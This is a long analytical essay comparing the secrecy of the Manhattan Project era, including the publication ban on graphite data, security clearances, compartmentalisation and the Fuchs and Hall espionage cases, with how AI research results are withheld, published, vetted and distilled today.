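The carbon measurement is the usual evidence that withholding mattered. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. German physicists turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of the wartime reactor programmes, follows the conventional account of Bothe's error. In that account, he found that neutrons diffused about 35 centimetres through graphite instead of the correct 50 or so, possibly because boron and cadmium contaminated his sample.

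Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They went back to the German reports and reworked the measurements. Physicists express absorption as a capture cross-section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron. Both sides calculated it from the formula

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where *N* is the number of atoms per unit volume, *L* is the diffusion length, and σₛ is the cross-section for scattering, in which a neutron bounces off without being absorbed. Bothe and Fermi both took σₛ to be about 4 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), from a measurement made at Columbia in 1935. The modern value is 4.93. Correcting it lowers Bothe's figure for his graphite from 9.2 to 7.7 thousandths of a barn. But the graphite really was bad. It contained more boron than any that the Americans considered using,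 and boron absorbs neutrons voraciously.

Fermi's secret figure for carbon, 3.0 thousandths of a barn, is close to the modern value of 3.15. Park and colleagues think the match was largely accidental, because his method had errors of its own and the commercial graphite he used should have given a higher reading. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted 3.0 from theory. If Fermi had published his figure, the Germans would therefore have learned that Heisenberg was probably right and that Bothe's sample was at fault.

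The Germans found out about the sample anyway, when Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron in April 1941. When the German Army reviewed the project in February 1942, it acknowledged the impurities in its report but rejected graphite because nobody could make it purer in practice. The Americans solved the problem with exceptionally clean petroleum coke from a refinery in Pennsylvania, hotter furnaces and the highest priority in the war economy, while Germany was short of coke even for steel.

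This argument is strong for 1942 but weaker for 1940. Germany's leading maker of pure graphite had used American petroleum coke until January 1940, and if Fermi had published a confident figure that summer, someone in Germany might have looked for the remaining stock, though this would have taken a good deal of luck and persistence. It is more defensible to claim that secrecy denied Germany a hint, and that most of its other difficulties came from a lack of materials and money. Secrecy also affected friendly scientists. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and the British followed them because they did not know Fermi's result either.

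### Whether the silence alerted the Soviet Union

When scientists stop publishing on a subject, outsiders can infer that the work has become secret. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, was a lieutenant in the Red Army in 1942 when he saw some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb programme. According to the Nuclear Museum's chronology, he also wrote to the physicist Igor Kurchatov.

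Flerov could have noticed the secrecy without being especially observant, because TIME had reported that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications. TIME also reported that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one because it lacked new research that was not secret.

His letter probably did not start the Soviet programme on its own. Scientific Russia also reports that intelligence had confirmed the Western work before Flerov came back from the front in 1943. Open publication had already prompted a similar proposal. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, drew on recent papers, most of them published abroad, to argue that a chain reaction in uranium-235 was possible. Soviet physicists thus learned about the science from American papers, and about American intentions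 when those papers stopped appearing. Breit's committee could have hidden the gap only by letting through a steady supply of unremarkable papers on fission, and too few physicists were left to write them.

### The odds that a result stays unpublished

A simple model shows why the number of laboratories matters so much. Suppose one group has found something and keeps quiet, and *n* other groups are working on the same problem. Each has a probability *p* of finding the result, and having found it, a probability *q* of publishing. The chance that a given group publishes is *pq*, and the chance that it does not is 1 − *pq*. If the groups act independently, the probability that nobody publishes is

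(1 − *pq*)ⁿ

With two other groups, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.2, this is 0.9², or 0.81. With ten groups, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.8, it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. The numbers are illustrative. The first case resembles fission in 1940, when few laboratories could do the work and most wanted to cooperate, and the second resembles a larger field whose members publish by habit.

The assumption of independence is false in at least two ways. Groups read the same literature and tend to find the same things at the same time. Weart lists three groups that found fission neutrons by March 1939. He also lists researchers in four countries who worked out, between June 1939 and February 1940, that a reactor would run if someone found a good moderator. One group's decision to publish also affects the decisions of others. Fermi was ready to withhold his results in March 1939 until he learned that the French had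 published, and then he saw no reason to.

An agreement deliberately creates this second kind of link. If the ten groups all keep a pact with probability 0.2, and with probability 0.8 it fails and everyone who finds the result publishes, the average *q* is still 0.8. But the probability of silence rises from 0.006 to about 0.2, nearly all of it from the case in which the pact holds. This is why Szilard spent so much effort on a single laboratory in Paris. The model also leaves out spies, and rivals who find the result and use it without publishing.

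Suppose that 50 AI research groups, 20 of them at universities, could find a particular training method. Each has a one-in-ten chance of finding it and, if it does, a nine-in-ten chance of publishing it. The probability that the method stays unpublished is 0.91⁵⁰, or about 0.9 per cent. If all 20 academic groups agree to withhold the method and keep the agreement perfectly, the probability rises to 0.91³⁰, or about 6 per cent. Fifty is a cautious number, since hundreds of institutions submit papers on large models.

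### GPT-2 and the debate of 2019

AI researchers had their first large public argument about withholding results in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs. OpenAI described the model in a paper but at first withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications" such as automated disinformation. It released the smallest version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the complete model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

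GPT-2's method was public from the start, so only the cost of training kept others from reproducing the model. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a replica of the full model, trained on donated cloud computing. OpenAI's caution had delayed the general release of such a model by about six months. Nobody showed that much harm followed the release, which could mean either that the delay gave people time to prepare or that there had been little to fear.

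Some prominent researchers had called the decision futile, or a way of creating hype, while others welcomed the discussion it started. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, trace most of this disagreement to three beliefs. People differ over whether misuse is a greater risk than leaving AI in the hands of a few rich organisations, and over whether withholding works when someone else may release the same thing. They also differ over whether much more dangerous systems are coming, in which case practising restraint on harmless ones may be worthwhile.

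Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that "open" and "closed" are poor descriptions of a release, because a group can choose what to publish (a paper, code, data or weights), when and to whom. Few groups publish everything needed to repeat their work, and they often withhold material for convenience or profit. Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that companies could use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves, and they want established procedures and institutions to decide such cases. The physicists of 1940 had such an institution in Breit's committee, whereas OpenAI decided about GPT-2 by itself.

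The third belief has held up best. GPT-2 looks weak now, but how to handle a dangerous model has become a practical question. It is harder to say whether the practice run helped, because the leading companies later became much more secretive, in large part because of competition.

### How AI researchers publish now

Companies withhold most of what matters about their best systems. They seldom release the training code, and the makers of the leading closed models sell access without releasing the weights. Some of this withholding is for safety. As early as 2019, Google said that it reviewed its research for possible abuse before sharing it. The review considered how the risk compared with the benefit, how novel the work was, and whether anything could reduce the harm. Outsiders cannot tell which papers such a review stopped, or whether it stopped them for safety or commercial reasons.

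Company secrecy lacks most of what made the wartime agreement bearable. Rival firms do not share withheld papers with a common list of trusted readers, and their researchers have no promise of later publication. The researchers receive high salaries instead, so the companies have in effect adopted Szilard's idea of paying people not to publish. Barnett and Scher list securing algorithmic secrets as an open problem of AI governance, both for the companies that would have to do it and for governments that might encourage it.

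Conferences push academics to share their results rather than withhold them. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted in 2019 that many leading conferences were moving towards open review and asking for code and data. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began to require authors to discuss the possible harms of their work. Writing such a statement makes an author think about misuse, but only when the work is finished and the author wants to publish. Nobody at the conference can keep a paper out of circulation as Tate could, since by then it is often online.

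At universities, authors mostly decide for themselves whether to withhold a result. A tenured professor can wait, but a doctoral student who finds a way to halve the cost of training a model has strong reasons to publish at once, because the paper leads to a job and another group may post the same idea next month. A student who withheld the result would, like Anderson in 1940, give up the main product of several years' work.

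Proving the date of a withheld paper, which was a problem for the physicists, is now easy. A researcher can compute a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short string that nobody could realistically produce from a different text, and post it publicly. If the paper appears years later, anyone can check that it existed when the hash was posted. The hash serves the same purpose as Szilard's postmark, but it does not give a student a publication to show an employer or make the withheld method available to colleagues who would have tested and improved it.

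Cryptographers later tried voluntary review of their own papers. They dealt with one government agency and had a fairly clear idea of its concerns. AI researchers would first have to agree on whom to consult about a new training method.

### What the lag between closed and open models measures

Companies that withhold their models' weights gain some time before comparable models become free to download. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap also depends on the task, and in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber", Epoch AI (October 2026) found a longer one for cybersecurity.

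The three months refer to the gap in overall performance on a set of tests, not to how long a method stays secret. Developers of open models may have copied a closed method, found it independently, trained on a closed model's answers or reached the same score in some other way. The figure also excludes companies' unreleased systems, so the distance to the best models in existence may be greater. Developers can also tune an open model to do well on familiar tests, which would leave it further behind in ordinary use than its scores suggest.

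Seaborg's plutonium papers went unpublished for five years. If models of similar ability become downloadable within three to seven months, as the rough estimate suggests, a company that keeps its weights private gains time to prepare defences but cannot expect to keep the ability out of circulation. A university group that withholds one method can expect to achieve less, because that method is one of many contributions to later models. Withholding could achieve more if nobody else is close to finding the method, but the group may have no way to know whether that is so.

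### arXiv and the *Physical Review*

The nearest thing AI research has to Tate's office is arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers, usually before journal review. On 1 October 2026 it limited every submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, described the limit as a stopgap. Until AI tools arrived, the effort of writing kept nearly everyone's output low, and arXiv's volunteer moderators handled the exceptions. Monthly submissions then nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and arXiv received almost 9,000 support tickets in that last month.

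The cap shows that arXiv can impose a rule on every field at once, but also that such a rule is easy to get around. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. Submissions rose again in October, to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate hardly changed, and one month is too short to tell whether the cap slowed the growth.

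Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's limit on submissions ties the pace of science to the time its volunteers can spare. She argues that researchers who work with AI agents can now go from a question to a result in days, and that even rejected papers count towards the limit. Her concern is that good work has to wait. For someone worried about dangerous work, the problem is that the limit applies to the number of papers, regardless of their content. It would not have kept FlashAttention from being published, since that required only one paper.

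Breit's readers, by contrast, ignored quantity and asked what a paper would tell an enemy. arXiv's moderators check that a submission is original, scholarly and in the right category, and their published criteria do not mention dangerous results. If arXiv had added a check for dangerous results and spent fifteen minutes on each paper, September's submissions would have taken about 10,000 hours, the full-time work of some 63 people. A government or a few large companies could easily pay for that, and only a fraction of the papers concern AI. Finding readers who could recognise a dangerous paper would be harder, especially when it describes a general training method.

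A refusal by arXiv would also achieve little, because the researcher could put the paper on a personal website and the code in a public repository the same afternoon. In 1940, an American physicist whom the *Physical Review* turned away had few other ways to reach his colleagues.

### When a delay helps

Computer security researchers often delay publication successfully. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, waits for a repair and then publishes. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite this practice as evidence that a delay can be useful even if the result is bound to come out. A university group that discovers how to strip the safeguards from a widely used model could do the same, since the company that runs the model can fix it in the meantime. But if people have already downloaded the model's weights, no repair will reach every copy.

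Capability research seldom reveals a flaw that someone could fix. If a group withholds a cheaper training method for six months, the delay helps only if somebody uses that time, for example to test what a cheaper and therefore more widespread model could do. The group would have to tell that person about the method, so it would still need trusted readers. In 1940 Breit could find such readers by writing to a few colleagues he knew personally. He could also count on nearly every American nuclear physicist wanting Germany to lose.

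## Security clearance and the division of knowledge

In 1940, Gregory Breit chose readers whom he or his colleagues knew. The bomb project later employed tens of thousands of strangers, so the Army relied on background investigations instead. It also limited what each person could learn, so that mistakenly trusting one employee would do less damage.

### Investigation, decision, waiver and removal

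The National Defense Research Committee had required clearances since 1940, under rules it copied from the Army and Navy. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, describes how the Army enlarged the system after 1942. Everyone went through a routine check. Investigators did a more thorough one when the first found something worrying, or when it found too little information, which was common for scientists who had recently arrived from abroad.

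Trained people were scarce, so the project's leaders decided whom to clear by weighing the risk a person posed against what he or she could contribute. General Groves held that every security decision had to serve the completion of the bomb, and that speed mattered most.

Robert Oppenheimer came to Los Alamos with only an interim clearance. He had given money to Communist-supported causes, and his wife and brother had belonged to the party. On 29 June 1943 Boris Pash, who ran Army counterintelligence on the West Coast, reported that Oppenheimer might still have a connection with the party. Pash recommended warning him in Washington and giving him two bodyguards who would also watch him, without insisting on his removal, because he expected Oppenheimer to protect his reputation and the honour that success would bring. In July Groves ordered the clearance regardless of what was in the file,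 calling Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project".

The project could remove people without a hearing, but most of those who broke the rules had only been careless, and they got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. The project handled more than 1,500 leak cases and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Suspected spies lost their jobs, and when possible the Army drafted them into posts where it could watch them. It sent one man dismissed from the Chicago laboratory, a reserve officer, to northern Canada. Agents found secret papers in his baggage and had him moved to the Pacific.

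### Groves's rule and the Los Alamos colloquium

Groves called compartmentalisation, his rule that people should learn only what their jobs required, "the very heart of security". Army regulations divided employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that no supplier could guess the purpose. Workers at the electromagnetic plant received a plausible but false account of what they were making. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

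Scientists at different sites needed to share some information, and in June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange. The information had to benefit the work at both sites. The agreement named the people who could exchange it and excluded information about production piles, weapons and schedules. Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person to discuss the most sensitive matters.

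At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer accepted fences, guards and tight controls on outside contact in return for free discussion within the laboratory. Staff could see a document if it would help them work more effectively, and a weekly colloquium covered the whole laboratory's technical problems. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* reports that Groves complained about how much people were discussing. He and Oppenheimer agreed to admit scientific staff to the colloquium but not technicians. Groves still forbade talk of production schedules, although the bomb designers needed to know when uranium and plutonium would arrive.

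Groves claimed that his rule also made people work faster, because it made them "stick to their knitting". Few of the scientists agreed. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month and compared the policy to working with three hands tied behind one's back. Leo Szilard told Congress that the country could have had uranium-235 eighteen months earlier if people in different compartments had been able to put their knowledge together. That figure is hard to believe, since most of the delay at the separation plants came from engineering problems, such as the barrier that Columbia spent years developing. In September 1945, James Franck conceded that the Army had been right to be unrelenting, but thought the policy had wasted talent and time.

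Withholding information also created a safety hazard, which is easier to verify than delays. Richard Feynman later described how workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium solutions without knowing that water slows neutrons, which lets a much smaller quantity of uranium-235 start a chain reaction. Nobody had told them because the information was considered part of bomb design. Los Alamos had to send Feynman to explain the danger before the plant could operate safely.

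The Los Alamos colloquium supports Oppenheimer's side, though less strongly than it appears to. His laboratory solved the hardest design problem, how to compress a ball of plutonium evenly with explosives, in little more than a year. But it also had the best physicists and priority for other resources, which may also explain its speed.

### Fermi and Szilard

The clearance system began badly. On 13 August 1940 an Army intelligence officer reported on the two men who were trying to produce a chain reaction at Columbia. He called Enrico Fermi "undoubtedly a Fascist", described Szilard, whose name he misspelt, as very pro-German, and recommended against employing either of them on secret work. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) points out that the report ended by assuring its readers that the information came from highly reliable sources. Fermi had in fact left Italy because its laws against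 Jews threatened his wife, and Szilard had fled Berlin within weeks of Hitler's taking power.

An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that if officials had followed this advice, there would have been no bomb and the atomic age would have come later. The delay is a safe conclusion, but a bomb might still have been built, since British scientists worked out independently that one was feasible and Eugene Wigner could have carried on much of the reactor theory. The work would have taken longer without Fermi, who knew more about slow neutrons than any other experimenter in America and was still an Italian citizen when his pile started up in December 1942.

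The officials ignored the advice on Fermi and partly followed it on Szilard, who worked at Chicago but never received clearance for Los Alamos. In October 1942 Groves drafted a letter asking the Attorney General to intern Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war, but the letter never went out. According to the essay, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, refused to sign it, while the Department of Energy credits a hasty telegram from Compton.

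In June 1943 security officers proposed to stop following Szilard because they had found nothing. Groves refused. He wrote that one letter or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information, so the surveillance had to continue until they knew that Szilard was completely reliable, a standard no investigation could have met. Szilard sometimes evaded the agents, then came back and offered them coffee.

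### Lomanitz, Weinberg and Bohm

Three of Oppenheimer's students at Berkeley had a harder time. In early 1943 investigators learned that Communists at the Radiation Laboratory were passing information to party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice-consul in San Francisco. A party leader had told one employee to stay in his job to learn about the secret work.

Rossi Lomanitz was 21 and was helping to organise a union at the laboratory. In July 1943, days after Ernest Lawrence had picked him for a more senior position, his draft board cancelled his deferment. He was never charged with espionage, but he spent the rest of the war in the Army, despite protests from Lawrence and Oppenheimer.

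The evidence against Joseph Weinberg was stronger. The FBI had a microphone in the home of Steve Nelson, a Communist organiser, and believed that it had recorded Weinberg describing the laboratory's work. But prosecutors could not use the recording, according to an FBI memo quoted in the notes for chapter ten of the historian Gregg Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Weinberg lost his post at the University of Minnesota. He was tried for perjury in 1953 and acquitted.

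David Bohm, the most gifted of the three, lost access to his own research. Oppenheimer wanted him at Los Alamos, but the Army would not clear him. His doctoral work on the scattering of nuclear particles became secret because it was useful to the project, so he could not write it up as a thesis. Berkeley gave him the degree after Oppenheimer vouched for the results. In 1949 Bohm refused to answer questions from the House Committee on Un-American Activities. A court acquitted him of contempt of Congress, but Princeton did not renew his appointment, and he went to Brazil. He did his later work, on the foundations of quantum mechanics, outside the United States.

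The counterintelligence history treats the Berkeley cases as successes because the leaks stopped. It counts another success in 1944, when the laboratory dismissed a leading scientist who had met Soviet consular officials. The scientist was almost certainly Martin Kamen, who had helped discover carbon-14. Kamen said he had been helping one of the officials find experimental treatment for a colleague with leukaemia, and he later won a libel case against a newspaper that had called him a spy. The Army stopped real leaks at Berkeley, but it used the same methods on people who were never shown to be guilty.

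### Fuchs and Hall

Klaus Fuchs had been an active Communist in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933. He received his security clearance in 1941, according to the British government historians' *What's the Context?* (2020). Kassimeris and Price's *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (2023) recounts that the security service MI5 had doubts, but the physicist Rudolf Peierls needed Fuchs and vouched for him. Fuchs offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1942, according to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*.

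When Klaus Fuchs came to America in 1943, the Americans did not investigate him. Groves accepted an assurance that British security had cleared every member of the British team. At Los Alamos, Fuchs worked on the theory of implosion, the method for compressing plutonium, and gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of it. MI5 watched him for several months in 1947 but found nothing, because he had temporarily broken off contact with the Soviets. That November, the American Atomic Energy Commission cleared him for a visit sixteen days after receiving the request. Intercepted Soviet messages exposed him in 1949, and a London court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison.

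Clearance failed in a different way with Theodore Hall, who graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. He approached Soviet representatives in October 1944, some nine months after he started work, so no investigation before his appointment could have found evidence of spying. He and Fuchs did not know about each other, and Soviet scientists could check one man's account of implosion against the other's. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but he never faced trial.

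Stricter compartmentalisation would not have made much difference to what Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave the Soviet Union, because both men worked on implosion and had to understand it. The existing restrictions probably did limit what David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos who also spied for the Soviets, could pass on. Technicians could not attend the laboratory's colloquium, and his sketches were crude compared with Fuchs's reports.

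The project's leaders did not suspect this espionage. The project's internal history, written during the work, concluded that prompt action had kept any substantial information from getting out. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes the passage, along with praise for agents who had posed as hotel clerks, exterminators and gamblers. A security service can count only the spies it catches, so a low count can mean good security or poor detection.

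### Excluding the needed, admitting the disloyal

Screening can exclude loyal people and admit people who will leak. Investigators can reduce one error by accepting more of the other, but when leakers are rare, most of the people that even a good test excludes will be loyal. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 researchers would leak, and that an investigation flags 70 per cent of leakers and 5 per cent of everyone else. It removes 7 leakers and about 500 loyal researchers, and 3 leakers still get in. These numbers are invented, and real investigators may do better or worse.

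Even three leakers in 10,000 can be too many, because one person is enough to give a secret away. Screening also excludes some skilled researchers, and the project then loses all the work they would have done. It therefore works best when few people need to know the secret, and works badly for something that thousands of people use.

Groves understood that the result also depends on the weight given to each error. In 1954 he testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the law then in force (Atomic Archive, *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Under that law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, clearance depended on whether access would endanger the common defence or security. Groves took this to mean that a 5 or 10 per cent chance of danger was enough to refuse clearance, however useful the person was. In 1943, before the Act, he had looked at much the same record and put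 Oppenheimer's usefulness first.

### Loyalty disputes at the universities

After the war, universities and Congress began to apply political tests to people who had no access to secrets. In 1949 the regents of the University of California required employees to swear that they did not belong to the Communist Party. In August 1950 they dismissed 31 professors for refusing, though they accused none of them of being Communists. Berkeley's physics department, the home of Lawrence's laboratory, lost several of its best theorists through dismissal or resignation. In 1952 the state supreme court ordered the university to take the non-signers back in *Tolman v. Underhill*. The defendant, Robert Underhill, had negotiated the Los Alamos contract.

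A dispute over students began in May 1949, when it became public that Hans Freistadt, a Communist at the University of North Carolina, held an Atomic Energy Commission fellowship. He was studying general relativity and had no access to secret information, but Congress still required the FBI to investigate every fellow. The National Academy of Sciences objected that such checks would discourage students and did nothing for security when the work was open. That objection applies equally to a student writing a paper on AI training methods for a public conference.

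Oppenheimer was still advising the government when it suspended his clearance in December 1953. A three-man board heard the case in the spring of 1954. It found him loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his associations and partly because of his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result by four votes to one, with Henry Smyth of Princeton dissenting. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 the Department of Energy, the commission's successor, vacated the decision because it had come from "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations" (quoted in *Oppenheimer security hearing*).

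Scientists concluded from the Oppenheimer case that they could lose their clearance for giving unwelcome technical advice. The government had this leverage over Oppenheimer because his advice depended on access to secrets, and it had no comparable leverage over academics without clearance.

In Britain, Fuchs's arrest also harmed colleagues who had done nothing wrong. MI5 intercepted Peierls's letters and telephone calls and found no evidence that he was a spy. Kassimeris and Price report that stricter vetting then kept some scientists out of classified work, and that suspicion fell most heavily on foreign-born or left-wing people. An investigation that gave more weight to Fuchs's past before his appointment might have spared them.

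### What clearance would mean in an AI laboratory

Today a government agency must sponsor an applicant for a security clearance before an investigation can begin. Investigators then examine the applicant's background, the agency usually decides whether to grant the clearance, and monitoring continues for as long as the clearance lasts (Congressional Research Service, 2013). A university cannot clear its own staff, and an agency has no reason to sponsor people who do not need classified information. Most university AI research involves no classified information, so a law that required clearance for capability work would have to either classify some of that work or create a new kind of vetting.

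Requiring clearances would also exclude much of the field, because with rare exceptions only American citizens can hold one. Fermi would not have qualified in 1942. Students on temporary visas earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science. The Global AI Talent Tracker, published by the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS in 2022. Of the leading researchers who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, and some of these people have since become Americans. Even so, a laboratory with twenty doctoral students could easily lose ten of them.

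Delay would be a problem for citizens. A Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in early 2025, longer than many AI projects take from first experiment to submitted paper. A new clearance requirement would lengthen the queue. ClearanceJobs' *State of the Security Clearance Process* (2025) describes an earlier backlog of over 500,000 investigations at the Defense Department, which led Congress to reform the system in 2004.

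Compartmentalisation would be even harder on a campus. Doctoral students have to explain their whole thesis to examiners, and research groups find mistakes by letting people working on something else ask questions. For this reason, the universities that accept classified work have mostly put it in off-campus contract laboratories. Hatz reviews work by Zaidi and Dafoe, who use the early nuclear years to argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's ability to deliberate. The uranium solutions at Oak Ridge are an example. In an AI project, the people who test a model for dangerous behaviour may need to know how others trained it.

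### Vetting without clearance

Governments already screen many academic researchers who have no access to classified information. American visa officers can refuse students they suspect of seeking sensitive technology. Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of using civilian research for military purposes. Applicants for federal grants must disclose foreign jobs and funding, and a 2022 law excludes members of certain foreign recruitment programmes. Export rules can restrict what a laboratory shares with foreign nationals, though they largely exempt published research.

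Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme is closer to a clearance. Since 2007, postgraduates from most countries outside Europe have needed a certificate before they can apply for a visa to study certain sensitive subjects, and since 2021 the scheme has covered researchers too. The Foreign Office looks at the applicant's background and proposed research. Nationals of close allies, including the United States and Japan, are exempt. A student with a certificate can publish and talk to anyone in the department, so the scheme avoids most of the drawbacks of clearance. But it cannot detect someone who, like Hall, decides to pass on secrets after arriving, and it does not cover British citizens.

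Disclosure rules also produce wrongful exclusions. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding ties to China from a federal funder. They dropped the case a year later, after officials confirmed that he had not been required to disclose those ties.

American politicians proposed much broader restrictions in 2025. In January Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban joint AI research with Chinese institutions and companies. In March Representative Riley Moore proposed to end student visas for Chinese citizens. In May the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced that the government would aggressively revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. But in August President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. The House of Representatives attached the SAFE Research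 Act to its annual defence bill. The act would have denied federal research money to scientists who had recently worked with people affiliated with certain foreign institutions, even as co-authors. Universities objected, and Congress left it out of the final law.

Other proposals concern access to particular data. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends verifying the identity of everyone who joins a planned government cloud for scientific data and keeping the most sensitive data inside the national laboratories. AI Forge instead screens every foreign participant. Restricting access by dataset affects far fewer people than screening by nationality, and it protects information that outsiders do not already have.

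### Theft, insiders and distillation

The case for clearance starts with the theft of AI secrets. CSIS reports that FBI officials have warned of efforts by China and other states against American AI companies, and that OpenAI has disclosed breaches of its internal systems. Unreleased weights are an obvious target. Insiders also steal secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and software while he was secretly working with Chinese technology firms. As companies tighten their security, spies may turn to universities that have access to the same models or data. Soviet intelligence similarly cultivated people who already worked at Berkeley and Chicago.

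This justifies checks on a few university researchers, such as those who handle a company's unreleased weights or work with restricted government data. Even for them, an investigation may not be the best protection. CSIS describes Chinese hackers who used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts, and better computer security would do more to stop them than investigating researchers' backgrounds. Hatz also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would leave rival AI teams close behind.

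Most university capability work is published, so there is little to steal. FlashAttention's developers published their method and code, so a foreign company could use both without placing an agent at Stanford. Requiring security clearances for the developers would have restricted who could make the discovery without affecting who could use it. An agent might see a result a few months before publication and gain practical knowledge that papers leave out, but that advantage is hardly enough to justify excluding half the students.

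Some copying does not require a breach. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models ("US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...", The Next Web, September 2026). In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects its answers and uses them to train another model to produce similar ones. The developer never sees the strong model's weights or training code and needs only an account, or many accounts if the owner tries to block the traffic.

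Reuters reported in "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals..." (November 2026) that distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Companies can limit it by checking who their customers are and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but requiring a security clearance for every professor and student in the country would not have stopped it.

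## Secrecy imposed by law on research results

The Atomic Energy Act binds people who never agreed to secrecy, as well as those who accepted it in return for access when they applied for a security clearance. A professor who has never worked for the government can break the Act by publishing a weapon design that she worked out herself. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor are the only American statutes that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

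### How Congress defined Restricted Data

Senator McMahon's first draft, in December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science open and restricted only the related technical information. *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* (Wellerstein, 2022) compares this to tanks, where the idea is public but the details of a particular model may be secret. The military doubted that the distinction would work for nuclear physics, and Congress found the line hard to draw. Early in 1946 General Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press, and McMahon's committee rewrote the bill. Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data (2013), dates the new secrecy provision to April.

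The final text of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Atomic Archive, 1946) defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with all data on producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. In 1954 Congress added weapon design and updated some terms, but kept the same three subjects.

The definition covers "all data" on its subjects, whether or not the government produced the data or an official considered them dangerous. Anything that fits the definition is therefore secret from the moment it exists, which is why people call it "born secret" or "born classified". McMahon meant this to restrain the new Atomic Energy Commission. Congress made the category as wide as possible and allowed the commission only to remove information from it, so that the commission, in his words, "can only reduce—it can not enlarge—the scope of the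 crime". A classification officer who reviews a nuclear document identifies information that the law already makes secret.

| | Ordinary classification | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | Presidential orders, backed by the Espionage Act | The Atomic Energy Act |
| Coverage | Mainly information the government owns or controls | All data on three nuclear subjects, whoever produces it |
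| Start of secrecy | When an official classifies the information | When the information comes into existence |
| Power to end it | The classifying agency or the President | The Department of Energy, in some cases jointly with the Defense Department |

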